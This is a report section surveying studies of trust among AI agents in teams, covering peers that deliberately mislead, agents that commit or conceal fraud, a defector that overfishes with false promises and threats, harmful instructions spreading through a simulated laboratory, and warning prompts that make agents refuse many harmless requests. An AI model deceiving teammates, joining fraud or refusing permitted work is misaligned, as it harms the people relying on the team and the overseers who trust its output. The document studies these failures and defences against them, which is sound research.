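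In one test, one peer was right and the other three deliberately gave wrong answers, backed by reasoning with small errors. Of eight models, three did better with the reasoning than without it, three did worse and two did the same. GPT-5-mini fell the most, from 87.5% without the reasoning to 75.0% with it, compared with 82.5% when it worked alone. The test had only 40 questions, so this was a difference of five questions.

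A false code comment could be enough to mislead older models. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o that noticed an error in a program but accepted the same faulty code when a comment said the bug had been corrected.

### The price of checking

Checking is more reliable than reading reasons, but it takes time and money. In Chen's survival game, introduced at the start of the report, checking costs a coin, but a wrong answer or a round where nobody acts can be fatal. The four agents must assemble a four-part password, and each knows one part. An agent can see which teammates have endorsed an answer for each of the other parts, but not the answer itself. In each round, it can pass, submit a password, or spend one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it.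 A correct password frees every surviving agent, and each scores a point for every coin it has left.

The scripted agent always holds the fourth part. An agent that checks this part gets its own answer, which it can use in the password instead of the scripted agent's. Spending a coin on this check therefore gives the agent both evidence about the scripted agent and a way to bypass it.

Suppose four agents remain, and one has three coins and is sure of every part of the password except the scripted agent's. If that part is wrong with probability e, submitting immediately earns an average of 3(1 − e). Checking first leaves the agent with two coins and, if nobody else submits in that round, a one in four chance of being eliminated, so it earns an average of 1.5. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if e is above 1/2. If checking didn't use up the round, the threshold would be 1/3. Because a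 cautious agent risks elimination as well as losing a coin, a model that does badly in this game might do well in a task where waiting is harmless.

Some models check often no matter who their partner is, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, and counted it as trust if the model with memory checked less. Chen tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played five series of games with a flawless partner and ten series of 11 games for each pattern of failures.

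### How trust formed, broke and recovered

The table shows the average number of checks per game. In the last column, the scripted agent was wrong in the first game and right in the other ten, and the average covers only those ten.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
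| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a flawless partner, the four larger models checked 58% to 85% less when they had memory than when they didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini checked somewhat less, but Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether that reduction is statistically significant.

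Chen concludes that a partner that fails in the first game earns less trust than a reliable one. This is true of Opus, GPT-5.1 and especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, which checked as much as if it had no memory of the ten games its partner got right. But Sonnet checked no more than it did with a flawless partner.

To test whether failures also break existing trust, Chen had the scripted agent play three games correctly and then fail in the fourth and fifth. In the games the agent played correctly, Opus averaged 2.51 checks instead of 1.33, and Sonnet averaged 2.87 instead of 2.20.

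The models also differed in whom they checked. After one early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro, like GPT-5.1, focused on the scripted agent, aiming 28% of its checks at it, compared with 3% without memory. Sonnet and Opus spread their checks over the whole team. But after failures in the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at the scripted agent and Sonnet 57%. The two Claude models could single out a bad teammate, but they needed more evidence than one failure.

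The timing of failures mattered too. When the scripted agent failed in games 1 and 5 instead of games 1 and 2, its share of the checks was only 37% with Opus and 24% with Sonnet. Chen suggests that the models remember a simplified story, in which two failures make a partner unreliable only if they come in a row.

Part of this difference comes from how the averages are calculated. When the failures come in games 1 and 5, the average includes games 2 to 4, when the agents had experienced only one failure. Suppose a model behaved in those three games as it did after a single failure, and in the last six as it did after two failures in a row. The scripted agent's share would then average about 43% with Opus and 46% with Sonnet. This accounts for more than half of the gap for Opus but only about a third for Sonnet.

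The remaining difference would not be irrational, because a run of failures suggests that a partner has broken down, while scattered failures look more like accidents. The models made almost the same total number of checks in both cases, so the timing of the failures mainly affected whom they checked.

Trust came back more slowly than it had formed, and a good early record didn't always help. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 4 and 5, and 55% at one that had failed in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at a partner that had failed in the later games (92% against 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% against 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro).

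GPT-5.1 scored highest in every condition, ranging from 3.80 coins per agent with a flawless partner to 2.60 when the partner failed in the first three games. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched it with a flawless partner, at 3.79, but fell to 1.92 after two early failures. Sonnet was steadier, falling from 3.08 to 2.71.

Trust also led to some deaths. Across all conditions with failures, about 5% of GPT-5.1's agents died because of a wrong password submission, compared with 0.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. But only 11% of GPT-5.1's agents died because nobody submitted a password, compared with 56% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

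The experiment leaves out much of what makes checking hard in practice. The puzzles were one- and two-digit sums, which a model can solve almost perfectly. The scripted agent followed a fixed schedule, so it couldn't learn when its teammates had stopped checking.

### Does the team's structure limit the damage?

A team can also be arranged so that a bad member does less harm, even if nobody identifies it. Huang and colleagues compared three arrangements of older models. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, agents exchange messages in both directions. In a hierarchical team, one agent oversees others that also exchange messages among themselves. The researchers made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle errors or by putting errors into a fifth of the lines in its messages.

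On a scale of 0 to 100, average performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to the overseer, which sees several agents' answers to the same part of the task. If so, much of the protection comes from having a second agent do the same job, which a linear team with a single programmer lacks because it has no other version of the program to compare.

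The comparison included only two systems of each type, which weakens it. One linear and one flat system did only programming, where a faulty agent lowered performance by 22.6 points on average. Both hierarchical systems also did mathematics, translation and text evaluation, where the losses were between 4.7 and 9.9 points. Depending on how the results were averaged, this difference in tasks could exaggerate the advantage of hierarchy, but it wouldn't explain the difference between linear and flat teams.

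Hierarchy also offers little protection against a bad agent at the top. In two of the other systems, Huang and colleagues moved the fault from the coding agent to one that instructed it. The programming score fell from 29.3 to 25.3 in one system and from 26.8 to 22.0 in the other. In the hierarchical system where two agents debate and a third judges, the faulty agent was a debater, so the experiment didn't test a faulty judge.

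Agents that made more errors sometimes did less harm. When the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems improved, because the errors became obvious and the other agents asked for corrections. Likewise, most systems coped better with syntax errors than with code that ran but did the wrong thing.

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. The Challenger adds an instruction that lets every agent dispute the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. The table gives programming scores for a linear team of three.

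| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| One agent with faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into one agent's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the defences recovered 96% of the loss in one case and 93% in the other. Neither defence requires anyone to identify the faulty agent. However, the Inspector can rewrite every message, so a bad Inspector could do more damage than the agent it is supposed to correct.

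### When the bad member takes what the others need

Correcting messages doesn't help much when the harm comes from a member's actions. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested this in GovSim, a simulation in which four agents share a resource such as a fishery. In each of 12 rounds, the agents discuss how much to take and then decide separately. One agent had instructions to be uncooperative, for example by overfishing, making false promises or threatening the others. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, planned this agent's messages and catches and revised the plan after every round.

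The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted on average.

| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only cooperative teams of the two GPT models kept the resource going for all 12 rounds, although Kulshreshtha and colleagues state in their summary that cooperative teams always did. Mistral 7B used up the resource in the first round even without a defector. With the stronger models, one bad member out of four halved the resource's life. An openly greedy agent ended the game fastest, while a deceptive agent took longer to ruin the resource.

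The other three agents could have kept the resource going, but only by taking much less themselves. When all four GPT agents cooperated, each took an average of 10 units per round, or 40 in total. In one sample plan, a greedy agent takes 25 units per round for as long as it can. To keep the total at 40, the others would have to halve their catches to 5 units each, leaving the defector with more than half of everything. Retaliation can be even worse. In another plan, an agent punishes overfishing by taking 40 units in every later round, which harms the innocent members as much as the guilty one. Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test countermeasures such as a limit on catches or a vote to exclude someone.

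Agents that notice wrongdoing may have no means to stop it. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that Google DeepMind ran a team of 100 agents on mathematics problems, and some of them submitted fraudulent work. Of the 100 agents, 62% never noticed the fraud, 14% took part in it, and 24% refused and raised the alarm but had no power to remove the fraudulent work or sanction anyone.

### Training a model to use a peer's record

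An agent that can't check a peer's answer can still judge the peer by how often it has been right before. Zhou and colleagues first tested whether models learn to do this from reward alone. They trained small models to answer questions with the help of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The models saw both peers' answers to the current question and to those from five earlier rounds.

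After training, the researchers changed the peers' behaviour in the current round. In one test, the peer with the good record was wrong and the one with the bad record was right. In another, both were wrong. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics problems.

| Current round | Peers give answers only | Peers also give reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 73.0% | 86.5% |
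| Roles swapped | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both peers wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

Accuracy fell only modestly when the researchers swapped the peers' roles. It would have collapsed if the model had relied on the peers' records, because the model would have followed the wrong peer. The model was therefore mostly judging the peers' current answers, not their records. It also depended heavily on its peers. When both were wrong, it solved 5.4% of the problems, compared with 64.9% when the researchers trained the same model to work alone.

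Their remedy, Epistemic Context Learning (ECL), splits the decision into two stages:

1. The model sees only the earlier rounds. It writes a profile of each peer's reliability and names the most reliable one.
2. The model sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the earlier rounds. It then gives its own answer.

In the first stage, the model hasn't yet seen an answer to the current question, so a persuasive one can't sway it. It earns one reward for naming the right peer in this stage and another for answering correctly in the second.

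Judging a peer's record can be easier than judging a single answer, because mistakes in judging individual answers tend to cancel out, as the noise does in Yemini and colleagues' trust values.

In the two-peer test, ECL raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics from 73.0% to 81.1% when peers gave only answers, and from 86.5% to 100% when they gave reasoning. Both the reward for naming the reliable peer and the separate stages mattered. When the researchers used the reward in a single stage, accuracy in the answers-only condition fell to 62.2%, because the model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current round instead of using the record.

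The main experiments used four peers and harder questions. With three deceptive peers that gave only answers, Qwen3-4B scored 82.2% with ECL on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 70.0% without the record. Qwen3-30B, a much larger model, scored 75.6% without the record. On the science questions, however, Qwen3-4B with ECL scored 67.5%, slightly below the larger model's 70.0%. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 50.0% with ECL, less than the 52.5% it scored working alone.

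The largest models used the two stages without extra training. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 90% to 100% on the science questions, though that is only four more correct answers on a 40-question test.

ECL also makes a model more vulnerable when a peer it trusts becomes unreliable. When the reliable peer and an unreliable one swapped roles in the current round, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash with ECL fell by more than 40%. This confirms that the model was using the record, but a deceiver could exploit that reliance by answering honestly until an important question came up. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying too much on a peer that later fails or comes under someone else's control. The experiments also always included one strong peer, so they did not test how a model chooses when all four are bad.

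### A memory of who is good at what

A peer may be reliable at mathematics and unreliable at looking up facts, so a single trust score for each peer can mislead. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep a record that depends on the type of question. A central model turns each question into a direction φ, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, so that similar questions point in similar directions. Each peer has a table of numbers, M, which starts at zero. Once the correct answer is known, the table changes as follows:

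M ← γ · M + η · c · φφᵀ

Here c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, η sets how much the new result counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of old results. The product φφᵀ stores the result under the type of question that produced it. The peer's score for a new question is φᵀMφ, which depends mostly on how the peer did on similar questions.

Suppose γ is 0.9, η is 1, and mathematics and fact-finding questions point in unrelated directions. A peer answers five mathematics questions correctly and then two fact-finding questions wrongly. Its score is about 3.3 for the next mathematics question, −1.9 for the next fact-finding question, and 0.7 for a question that is an equal mix of the two. The team can therefore keep using the peer for mathematics while bypassing it for fact-finding.

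This record has the same weakness as simpler trust scores that forget at a fixed rate. With these settings, a peer with a very long history of correct mathematics answers would have to get seven mathematics questions wrong in a row before its score dropped below zero.

Feng and colleagues also record which peers tend to be right or wrong together, because agreement between peers that share the same errors is weak evidence. In the main version, a peer's record in the memory shifts the central model's internal activity while it judges whether to trust that peer's answer. The system can instead send the question straight to the peer with the highest score, or weight the peers' votes by their scores.

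In one test, the peers were three small models with different strengths, and the researchers varied how strongly the record favoured peers other than the originally reliable ones. With the strongest shift, Σ-Mem raised the accuracy of the smallest central model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 46.2% to 71.1%. Without the memory, that model chose the same peer for about two-thirds of the questions. The largest central model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 71.0% to 77.0%.

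When half of the record favoured the original peers and half favoured the new ones, Σ-Mem made four of the five central models worse. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 68.9% to 66.0%. An ambiguous record is a reason to give the memory little weight and judge the answers directly, which the method did not do well enough. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory faithfully reflected the ambiguous record, and they leave balancing memory against direct judgement of the answers to future work.

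The memory also helped with kinds of questions it had not been trained on. Across six tests of such questions and five central models, it raised accuracy in 27 of 30 cases. Sending each question to the peer with the best record, without reading anyone's answer, was about 60.7% accurate, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and 57.5% for always using the best single peer. The gain is small, but choosing one peer per test could not have done much better, since picking the best peer for every test with hindsight would have given 60.8%.

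All of this requires someone to tell the system which past answers were right. Accuracy rose as the researchers increased the share of questions with this feedback from 5% to 100%. A team that seldom learns whether its work was correct would build this kind of memory slowly.

### Does suspicion reduce useful cooperation?

The main worry about making agents more suspicious is that they may also refuse honest teammates. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated laboratory with seven agents that ran on OpenAI models from 2024. In each run, an attacker sent a harmful instruction to one agent, which could carry it out, refuse it or pass it on to others.

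The researchers compared four defences. Two were general instructions. One told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told them to actively resist the spread of those messages. The other two defences gave each agent a false memory of refusing a different harmful request, and in one of them the agent also remembered warning the others. In a separate test, the researchers sent agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted. The table shows averages over five models.

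| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to beware and resist | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the team safer but much less cooperative. Suppose a team receives 1,000 unusual but harmless requests for every 100 attacks. A warning instruction would prevent about 10 harmful outcomes and cause about 350 extra refusals, or roughly 33 refusals for each harmful outcome prevented. That trade-off might be acceptable in a laboratory that handles dangerous materials, but not in an office where a refused request holds up everyone's work.

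The false memories made the team safer without making it less cooperative, so the trade-off is not inevitable. This may be because an example shows an agent what a harmful request looks like, while a general warning leads it to treat anything unusual as a threat. That would also explain the results for one version of GPT-4o. When it was told to beware and resist, its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%, whereas a memory of refusing left it at 91.7%. Both defences prevented the harmful outcome in every run.

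Suspicion doesn't always make agents safer. When GPT-3.5 was told to beware, it accepted fewer harmless requests, and the share of runs without the harmful outcome also fell, from 86.1% to 72.2%. The memories didn't help every model either. GPT-4o-mini avoided the harmful outcome in half of its runs with or without a memory of refusing, and improved only when the memory also included warning the others.

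Accepting odd requests is an imperfect measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. A team might refuse many of them and still do its ordinary work well. Huang and colleagues' two defences, the Challenger and the Inspector, provide more direct evidence because they were tested on the task itself. When no agent was faulty, the linear team scored 76.8 with both defences and 76.2 without them, so the extra scrutiny didn't reduce the quality of its programs. However, it did require another agent to read every message, even when no member was faulty.
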